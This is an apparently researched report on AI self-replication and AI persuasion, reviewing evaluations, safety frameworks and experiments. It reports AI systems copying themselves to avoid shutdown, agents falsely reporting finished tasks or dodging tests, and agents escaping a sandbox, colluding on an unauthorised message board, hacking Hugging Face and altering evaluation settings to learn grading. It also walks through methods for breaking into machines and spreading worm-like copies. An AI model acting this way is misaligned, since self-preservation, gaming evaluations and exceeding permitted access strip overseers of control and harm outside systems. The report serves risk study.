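In this version, the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows. It does if the systems cooperate, because a bigger group may be better at getting into new computers. There is then a critical size below which the group dies out and above which it grows, even if no individual system improves. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time and needs to succeed 20% of the time to grow. Each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate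 by only about 2.4%, but a group of about 463 would still be large enough to grow.

The critical size of 463 is not an estimate for real systems. Doubling the strength of cooperation in the same formula lowers it to about 86. The model also assumes that suitable computers never run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, and both assumptions favour growth. If most of the copies depended on the same security flaw, a single software fix might remove them all at once. Crawley and Tanaka call the theory a toy and don't claim that current systems are near a threshold. Even so, they are right that a safe result with 16 agents doesn't establish that 10,000 would be safe. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

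The speed of growth also matters. Zhou and Freeman think a small model spreading across cheap household devices might take days to double in number. A population that doubled every three days would still grow from one copy to about a thousand in a month if nobody removed any.

### Is replication dangerous in itself?

Even a growing population of copies causes little harm beyond the stolen computing time unless the copies do more than replicate. The AI Security Institute says the possible consequences range from a minor annoyance, like a particularly bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

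OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the closest level of tracking. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI therefore put replication on its research list but said it might promote it later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wanted replication tracked at the top level immediately. He pointed to the rapid growth of autonomy and to *RepliBench*, released that week, which he took to show that models were close. His deeper objection was that a policy of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed against a system that may find moves nobody has listed. By contrast, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, approved of the new research list ("This seems good") while criticizing much else in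 the document.

OpenAI is right that copying alone doesn't explain how thousands of people would die, which is roughly its threshold for severe harm. It also excluded replication that relies on capabilities it already tracks, so a model that spread by expert hacking should trigger the company's cybersecurity safeguards anyway. But a less skilled model that ran on badly secured computers, or rented machines with money it had earned, might never reach the threshold for those safeguards.

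Replication also fits the last of OpenAI's criteria unusually well, because a developer can withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous advice but may have no way to withdraw a population of copies. Waiting for a detailed threat model makes sense when a harm is reversible, but here the wait could last until it's too late to act. Top-level tracking in the meantime would mostly require OpenAI to do some testing and choose a threshold. On that narrower question, Mowshowitz has the better argument. OpenAI may yet come to agree, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is revising the framework.

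## What replication tests and incidents have shown

Nobody has publicly shown an AI system replicating fully, which would mean running a copy of its own weights on computers it obtained for itself, where nobody could stop it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as conceding in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Since 2023, agents have become able to do more of the work of self-replication when researchers make the rest easy. The first agents failed at most of the harder steps. By 2026, agents were completing the whole copying process, though on machines that the researchers had protected badly or not at all. The headline numbers mean little unless the reader knows what the researchers supplied.

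### The 2023 pilot

Kinniment and colleagues ran the first of these studies at METR. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave each agent one attempt at each of 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The hardest included retraining a small language model to handle longer texts and tricking a student volunteer into giving away a university login.

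The team chose tasks it thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that could replicate ought to pass nearly all of them.

The researchers also helped the agents by supplying accounts with online services for most of the tasks that needed them, because agents often failed to open their own. They overrode refusals to measure ability rather than willingness. A person watched the runs and intercepted messages to real people.

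The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but couldn't overcome the difficulties that came up. In the login task, one agent took more than a hundred actions with almost no human intervention, but it researched a different person with the same name, so it personalised its message for the wrong person.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate. But they wrote that the results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, with perhaps 100 times the effective computing power, unless developers also ran tests partway through training. That warning remains more relevant than the results, which concern models that are now more than three years old.

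### RepliBench and the missing pieces

*RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2025, is a much larger set of tests, with 86 tasks in 20 families covering the four abilities that the institute thinks replication requires. (The institute's announcement also mentions 65 tasks and seven models, but the paper's abstract gives 86 tasks and five models.) The agents worked in a sealed environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies.

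The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the institute counted only the hardest version of each task. The institute gave credit if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so a model could score 50% while failing most of its attempts. A model that succeeds 6.7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

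Whether ten attempts is the right allowance depends on the task. An agent that fails to rent a server can try again, but one that sets off an alarm while taking a company's model weights may not be able to.

The models did best at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting cloud computers and handling cryptocurrency. They could take weights from systems with simple security, but had trouble with more realistic defences. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some persuaded simulated people to give them money, but according to the AI Security Institute, they failed completely at financial companies' identity checks.

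The weaknesses that *RepliBench* found don't rule out every route to replication. Failing an identity check is a serious obstacle for an AI system acting alone, but a much smaller one for a system with a human accomplice. A system that breaks into other people's computers never needs a bank account, so the check doesn't hinder it at all. Later studies concentrated on this last route.

The institute also found that some models avoided tasks. They reported finishing when they had done nothing, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Some identified the environment as simulated and then refused to continue. In each case, the score would understate what the model could do.

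The institute concluded that the five models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge because models were improving quickly. That was 20 months ago, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations behind. The institute would have liked to run an end-to-end test in a realistic security environment next, but said the complexity of real systems made one hard to build.

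### The Fudan study: a complete copy, on a machine provided

A month before *RepliBench*, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published a more alarming result. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of the 32 systems tested could copy themselves from start to finish.

The team tested the whole process in a single task. It told each system to replicate, without explaining how, and gave it ten attempts. This was a stricter test than asking an agent to move a file, because an attempt counted as a success only if the copy was running on the target machine, responded to messages, and didn't depend on the original.

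But the team also supplied the target, and both machines were simulated on one physical server, so no owner would notice the copy and nobody had to pay for it. The systems also had access to their own weights, because the team mostly chose open-weight models. That choice was reasonable, because an agent built on one of OpenAI's closed models could copy its own software, but the copy would still send every question to OpenAI's servers and would stop working if OpenAI cut it off.

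Success rates rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are very rough because each model had only ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and seven in ten with a rate from 35% to 93%. The pattern across 32 systems is more convincing than either rate. The total of 11 systems that succeeded may be too low, because a system that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

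The Fudan team presented its result as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found that their own models could do only a few of the tasks related to replication. The team said that even the best models in its study ranked well below the companies' models on public leaderboards. It also complained that the companies had disclosed too little about the software around their models for anyone to repeat the tests, and it published its own software.

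The complaint is fair, and weak elicitation may explain part of the disagreement. The tests probably also differed in difficulty. Giving a system access to its target removes most of what was hard in *RepliBench*, including getting past realistic defences around the weights, passing identity checks and staying in place afterwards. A model could do well on the Shanghai tests and badly on *RepliBench* without either team having made a mistake.

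The team then tried three harder scenarios and saw at least one success in each. Systems copied themselves onto machines with missing software and restricted networks, and avoided a shutdown when instructed to. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being explicitly told to. This is evidence about propensity, which the main experiment didn't test. It shows that systems can behave this way in a situation researchers have arranged, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

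### Palisade Research: breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed one of the Fudan study's simplifications by requiring agents to break into the target computer before installing anything on it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the whole process in 81% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

Both were installing a Qwen model rather than copying themselves, so the 81% measures how well Claude can break into a computer and set up another developer's model there.

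Some Qwen models copied themselves, which is closer to the definition of self-replication. One with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and a newer one with 27 billion succeeded in 33%. Size is therefore not a reliable guide to what a model can do, at least across generations.

A successful copy could attack another machine and make a further copy. If each step in a chain of three succeeded at Claude's rate of 81%, the whole chain would succeed about 53% of the time. But Claude carries out only the first step, and a Qwen model has to carry out the other two. Even at Qwen's best rate of 33%, with one attempt at each step, the chain would succeed only about 9% of the time.

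Palisade also built a public simulator to extrapolate from its results. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the simulator's scenario for Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. If it started from one copy, the number of copies would have doubled about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, all as easy to break into as those in the laboratory.

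Those targets were deliberately vulnerable and weakly defended, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. Palisade called the simulated growth an upper limit, not a realistic baseline. The researchers had also instructed the agents to replicate, so the experiment measured whether they could replicate, not how likely they were to do so on their own.

Another study, described in a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that such agents fail most often at exploiting a weakness they have found. An agent running on an open-weight model found a weakness in its target about 80% of the time and exploited it in about 53% of those cases. Once inside, it copied itself 88% of the time, using helper tools that the researchers had prepared for that step. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

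Breaking in was clearly the hardest step, although the prepared tools made copying look easier than it is. If the success rate for exploiting weaknesses rose from 53% to 90% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise from 37% to 63%. This supports OpenAI's view that safeguards against expert hacking would also address much of the danger from replication, but it is less reassuring about open-weight models.

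### Anthropic's experiments with small models

Frontier models are so large that they need data-centre hardware, which limits where a copy could run undetected. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether much smaller models could replicate on cheap household devices. They reported several experiments, which press coverage often conflated.

One replication test checked whether a model could get itself working on unfamiliar hardware, the ability that would distinguish an AI system from a conventional worm. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested.

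Another test examined whether cheap devices could run a useful model. Anthropic split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 devices, since none had enough memory to hold it alone. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about 1,400 an hour, perhaps a thousand words. If replicating took 100,000 tokens, this group of devices would need about three days, which fits the researchers' estimate that such a population would take days to double. At 15 devices per copy, a thousand copies of this model would occupy 15,000 devices.

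The experiment that attracted the most attention tested the whole copying cycle. Anthropic built a network of eight simulated devices and planted an AI-driven worm on one of them. When driven by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the cycle, although Zhou and Freeman write that stronger models can too.

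This test had two large simplifications. The simulated devices didn't require a login, so the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The Dispute Index explains that GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Smaller models that might fit, with up to 30 billion parameters, managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them and couldn't yet do the whole job.

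#### The forecast

The claim that small models may be "months away" from self-replicating is a forecast. Zhou and Freeman measured how fast small open-weight models had improved and projected that, if the trend continues, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate and add that small models able to replicate with their own weights may be possible soon afterwards.

One result gives the forecast some extra support. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small models succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time in the first generation of copies and up to 84% of the time in later generations, which could draw on what earlier copies had learned. The models hadn't changed. A test of a single fresh copy could therefore underestimate what a population can do after running for a while.

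As of early December 2026, the forecast's deadline had not passed. A model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completing the same eight-device test would clearly confirm the forecast. But that would show only that a small model could spread between devices that require no login. For genuine self-replication, the model would also have to run on the devices it had taken over. Some real devices are better protected than others, and some owners and network operators would notice the spread. Matching GLM-5.2 is a necessary step toward the feared outcome, and perhaps the easiest to predict.

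Small models also still make elementary mistakes. After reading Anthropic's post, Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the computer that controls the lights at home and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules at first but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. It was far smaller than the models Anthropic tested, so its mistake is weak evidence about the forecast, but one such error can ruin a long sequence of steps.

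#### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and heads the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. In the posts that Nolan quotes, he pointed out that Anthropic's own test software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that the targets had no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and *The Register*'s Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

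Kurtzer is right that the eight-device test involved no hacking. He is also right that it fell short of self-replication, since switching off the separate server would have stopped the model directing everything. His complaint about agency, that the model was told to spread, is weaker. That instruction matters if the question is whether a model would spread unprompted, but a criminal could give the same instruction.

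The critics have a weaker case against the warning itself, which doesn't depend on this one test. Palisade's agents had already broken into computers and left working copies there, though they used larger models and better hardware. Nobody has shown a small model doing all of this on the kind of device Anthropic has in mind. Small models have trouble joining the steps together, so success at the separate steps is weaker evidence than Anthropic's headline suggests.

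### The Hugging Face break-in

In all of these studies' main experiments, researchers told the agents what to do. In July 2026, a large group of agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet. A comparison in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) indicates that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

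METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, although each was meant to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July, changing evaluation settings and retrieving private grading code.

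This was a serious loss of control, but it wasn't self-replication, since OpenAI had started all 1,200 agents. The agents came closest to meeting the part of the definition about obtaining resources, because they gained access to computers they had no permission to use. But according to the accounts, they used that access to get information about their test, not to run more copies of themselves.

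Neither account describes the other three parts: agents taking their own weights, setting up an independent copy on someone else's hardware, and keeping that copy running. The models behind the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could switch them off.

The incident is still important evidence about replication, mainly because of the agents' goal. They broke out of their environment and attacked another company just to find out how a test was marked, which fits the AI Security Institute's argument that a model wouldn't need any special desire to escape. If running a copy elsewhere had helped with the same goal, it's hard to see why they wouldn't have done that too.

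The number of agents matters too. Palisade and the Fudan team tested one system at a time, whereas more than half of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined a common effort. Crawley and Tanaka's toy model, in which a small group dies out but a large enough one can grow, assumes this kind of cooperation. The break-in makes that assumption more plausible, but it doesn't show that real agents would cooperate well enough to sustain a population.

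These findings may not generalise far. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills without the additional safeguards that protect its public products. An agent told to break into computers is more likely to break into the wrong one than an agent told to book a flight. METR's investigators also worked under tight limits, so their account of why the agents acted as they did is provisional.

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own at the end of July, in which Claude had compromised real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The environments were actually connected because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests, and Axios reports that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The models seem to have mistaken where the boundary was rather than decided to cross it. The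 incidents also show that an agent can do real damage without trying to escape if people misconfigure its environment.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the method works, though the result would be more reassuring if the reviewer had not been another copy of Claude.

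## What large-scale persuasion means and how it is measured

Persuasion comes in degrees, unlike self-replication, where a copy of the model either is or isn't running on another computer. Most persuasion is also harmless, as when doctors persuade patients to take their medicine or candidates persuade people to vote. A test for dangerous persuasion therefore has to specify which kind is dangerous and measure how much it changes what people believe or do.

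### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and information

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its aim and gives them room to deliberate. Manipulation bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

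Unlike persuasion, plain information isn't meant to push people in a particular direction, though it can still change their minds. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the arguments for and against a tax may well come away with a different view.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation slightly differently, as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding", so a hidden aim can be enough. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to slip good arguments for a policy into conversations about other things. Users may weigh each argument carefully without knowing that the company chose the subject and the side. This is manipulation under the report's definition. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, it isn't rational persuasion, because the aim is hidden, but it's debatable whether it bypasses anyone's reason.

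Both definitions fit people better than software, since it's unclear what a chatbot intends. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether its output can be manipulative if no human user meant to influence anyone. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids guessing at intentions by looking at behaviour. A system persuades if it acts as though the claim it promotes is true, and deceives if it doesn't. Testers can check this by changing what the system is told, for example by giving a sales chatbot evidence that a fund is failing. If the chatbot then moves its owner's money out of the fund but keeps telling customers that the fund is safe, it is deceiving them.

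### Three hard cases

A chatbot that openly argues for one side, uses only true facts and answers objections is engaged in rational persuasion. It's hard to object to any one of its conversations, though whoever runs it still decides what millions of people hear arguments about. A chatbot can also present facts too quickly for people to examine them properly. In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to argue from facts. Conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average, which would leave about 20 seconds per claim, so even true facts may persuade partly by their number.

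Whether invented facts count as deception can depend on how they came about. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, which is plainly deception, and found that this made it no more persuasive. Models also make false claims without being told to. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the AI Security Institute suggests that a model making a great many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker or less accurate ones. If deception has to be deliberate, only the model that was told to fabricate is a clear case. The listener may end up with the same false belief either way, so a good test should report how accurate a model's claims are, whatever the reason for the errors.

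The hardest case is a chatbot that selects only the facts that favour its side. It can give a false overall picture even if every sentence is true. Lawyers and campaigners often do this, and few people call it manipulation because the audience knows whose side they're on. Whether the audience knows this seems the right test for manipulation. A chatbot labelled as a party's campaigner can acceptably be one-sided, but one that poses as a neutral assistant misleads people about what they're hearing.

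Existing tests are poor at catching this. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI model look for eight manipulative cues in a chatbot's responses, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Leaving out inconvenient facts isn't one of the eight, so a chatbot that misled people only by omission would be scored as using no manipulative cues. Their measure of changed beliefs doesn't separate fair arguments from unfair ones either, which is why they call it "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Most numbers in this field therefore describe persuasion in the broad sense.

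### Two meanings of "large-scale"

A model could change people's views a lot, or change very many people's views slightly. Shifting 1,000 people by 40 points on a 100-point scale produces the same total change as shifting 100,000 people by 0.4 points, but the dangers are different. A 40-point shift might lead someone to hand over their savings or join an extremist group. A 0.4-point shift would hardly affect anyone's life, and nobody would notice it in themselves, but across an electorate it could matter in a close election.

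Some definitions combine the two senses or go beyond them. "Hypersuasion", a term that *The Ethics of Generative AI* takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, means influence that is both irresistible and cheap to use at scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), covers manipulation of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Manipulating a decision-maker needn't be large-scale in either sense, since a modest effect on one general could be enough.

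Audience size probably matters more than persuasive skill for influencing a whole population. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that content with high exposure often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If so, an average persuader with a huge audience will usually have more influence than a brilliant one with an average audience. Tests of AI models have mostly measured persuasive skill.

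### What AI might change

AI makes the conversation itself very cheap. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) put the computing cost at about $0.05 per conversation. But when they used Meta ads to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, the full cost was $3.68 per conversation, of which computing made up little more than 1%. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with a model would save on wages but would still have to pay to get people's attention.

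Unlike a television advertisement, a model can also tailor its argument to each person, either by using personal data, such as age and political party, or by responding to what the person has just said. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal data, the main focus of public worry, added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect.

The biggest change may be the number of conversations one organisation can hold at once. A canvasser talks to one household at a time, whereas a popular chatbot talks to millions of people, and its owner can alter all those conversations by changing one set of instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political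 views* that persuasion needn't be so blatant, and that a subtler change of emphasis might go unnoticed.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In a typical study, researchers recruit paid participants online and ask how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign each person either to a conversation with a model that tries to persuade them or to a control group, then ask the same question again. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in their politics, education and other traits, so the conversation is the likely cause of any difference between them afterwards.

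Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. The people who talked to the model finish at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because opinions would have drifted 2 points anyway.

Even when studies use the same 0–100 scale, what they measure also depends on what the control group does. Velez and colleagues had their control group chat about impressions of autumn, so their comparison measures the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards that argued for one side, so their results show how much a model adds to one-sided reading. Their cards on health were unusually convincing, which may partly explain why the model looked weakest on that subject.

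The results also depend on how persuasion is scored. An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point or that one person in fifty moved by 50. Akbulut and colleagues instead count how many people cross the midpoint to the model's side, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a change of mind but a move from 10 to 45 doesn't.

A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues say OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model in 2024. They object that messages that seem persuasive are often not the ones that change minds, so the ratings could greatly overstate or understate how persuasive a model is.

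#### Weeks later

An opinion measured a minute after a conversation may not last, so some researchers contact participants again later. Chen and colleagues found that a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% remained after a month. However, some participants drop out before the follow-up. About a third of Chen and colleagues' participants didn't return, and the result would be misleading if they had reacted differently from those who did.

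#### What people say and what they do

Agreeing with a statement takes almost no effort, so some researchers also measure actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited participants to sign real petitions. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only people who finished. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured donations of real money to charity.

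Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination changed attitudes and how many petition signatures it won. A developer that measured only attitudes could therefore misjudge which of its models was best at getting people to act. But signing a petition is a small act, and nobody knows how well it predicts more demanding ones. Researchers can't check how someone voted in a secret ballot.

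Nearly all of these experiments pay people to talk to the model, so they measure the effect of a persuasive conversation but not how often one would happen without payment. To find out, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and let people use it for weeks while it looked for natural openings to raise a political subject.

### From an experiment to a population

An invented example shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose a conversation shifts people by 10 points in a paid experiment. Outside the experiment, a campaign gets 5% of the population to have the same conversation, and half the effect lasts. The average opinion in the population then moves by

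10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 points.

The 5% reach is the least certain of the three numbers. Researchers have measured the immediate shift many times, and follow-ups give a rough idea of how much of it lasts. If the lasting share were 36% instead of half, the answer would be 0.18 points, and if it were 57%, about 0.29. Reach could plausibly range from a fraction of 1%, for a campaign that has to advertise for listeners, to half the population, for a company that already owns a popular chatbot. The answer would then range from about 0.025 points (at a reach of 0.5%) to 2.5 points.

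Some evidence supports the low end. Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot and offered people $1 to talk to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 users but led to only 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, or fewer than 1 for every 100 users.

The example also assumes that the conversation works as well at home as in a paid survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to compare the two settings for video advertisements. Their median guess was that the real-world effect would be about 14% of the survey effect, with guesses ranging from 1% to 60%. If 14% also held for chatbots, the 0.25 points would shrink to 0.035. Conversations may keep more of their effect than advertisements because a person has to take part in them, but that is also a guess.

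A quarter-point shift on an opinion scale is not the same as a quarter of a percent of the vote, because most people who move slightly stay on the same side, and rival campaigns would partly cancel each other out.

### Why a threshold is harder to set

A shift in opinion has no natural point at which it becomes dangerous. For self-replication, by contrast, a developer can tie the threshold to an event, such as a copy that keeps running without help. For pathogens, testers can at least check whether people with a model complete laboratory tasks that people without one can't. A persuasion threshold set too low, like the yellow line that most of Shanghai AI Lab's models crossed in 2025, doesn't help anyone decide which models to worry about.

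Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a higher threshold, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm could reasonably be expected. The company doesn't specify how large a change is substantial. It labels this threshold "exploratory" and calls the research behind it nascent. It doesn't label its thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks exploratory.

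The harm from large-scale persuasion is hard to assess, largely because it depends on things a test of the model can't measure. A model that is harmless in an app with a thousand users might be influential in one with a billion. The harm also depends on what the model argues for, because a model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory could use the same skill to spread one.

Even a model's skill at persuasion varies with the subject and the country. Akbulut and colleagues tested one model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It was most effective on financial questions and least effective on health questions, and the results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A developer would need separate thresholds for different subjects and places, or a single threshold with a very wide margin. Counting manipulative cues instead wouldn't solve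 this, because the model used far more of them when told to but was often no more effective.

Developers could set the threshold for a product instead of a model. A company knows how many people use its chatbot and can measure how often they discuss politics with it, so it could combine those figures with the effect found in experiments. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, whose developer may not know who is using it or how many people they reach.

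## What persuasion experiments have found

In experiments, talking with a chatbot for a few minutes moves the average person's opinion on a political issue by several points on a 100-point scale. Researchers have found this with many models, in several countries and on hundreds of issues, so the result looks solid. They are much less sure how large the effect is outside experiments, where people aren't paid to listen. The little evidence from such settings suggests it is far smaller.

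### The largest study

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025 and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. The 42,357 participants talked with 19 models, which argued for 707 political positions in all. Press accounts mention almost 77,000 participants, but that figure is the sum of the three experiments (76,977) and counts many people more than once.

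On average, people who had a conversation moved 9.4 points further than the control group. Those who initially disagreed with the position moved more, by 15.2 points, probably in part because people who already agreed had less room to move.

The researchers also varied several features separately to find out what makes a model persuasive.

| What changed | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
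| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, companies' closed models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue from facts and evidence | 2.3 |

Written messages also persuade people, but less effectively. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which AI-written messages shifted people's views even on polarised subjects such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

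Personalisation added the least, although it has worried the public since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have targeted individual voters in 2016. The evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive, and suggest that researchers may mean different things by "personalised". *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor making it interactive was clearly better than a generic message. The British result on interaction is more trustworthy because its sample was much larger.

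When the researchers gave open-weight models the same further training, bigger ones were reliably more persuasive, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer therefore can't assume that an update to an existing model is as persuasive as the version it tested.

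Extra training also made an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Kobi Hackenburg, the lead author, says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* that "very small, widely-available models" can match massive proprietary ones. Testing only frontier models would miss these small models.

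#### Facts, and how many of them are true

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Models told to use moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (hearing people out at length before arguing) were less persuasive than models just told to persuade. Human campaigners use both techniques, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the techniques may work less well when a machine uses them.

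The link between facts and persuasion is less clear than the headlines suggested. The correlation between the two across types of instruction was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models and found no overall benefit. It cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Facts therefore help some models and not others, and nobody has established why.

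Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

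To estimate what a determined campaign might achieve, the researchers looked at the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.1 points. The models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate. In the average condition, they made 5.6, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

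After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that making more inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive. A chatbot that told only the truth might therefore persuade people just as well, so fact-checking may not make persuasive AI harmless. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Lisa Argyle adds that the better argument can win, as democratic ideals hold it should, only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. None of these chatbots was meant to provide that.

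The finding that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month comes only from GPT-4o in the first experiment. At that rate, a 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points.

### Voters before an election

A companion study, which Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* at the same time, tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Lin and the Cornell professor David Rand worked on both papers, so neither is fully independent confirmation of the other.

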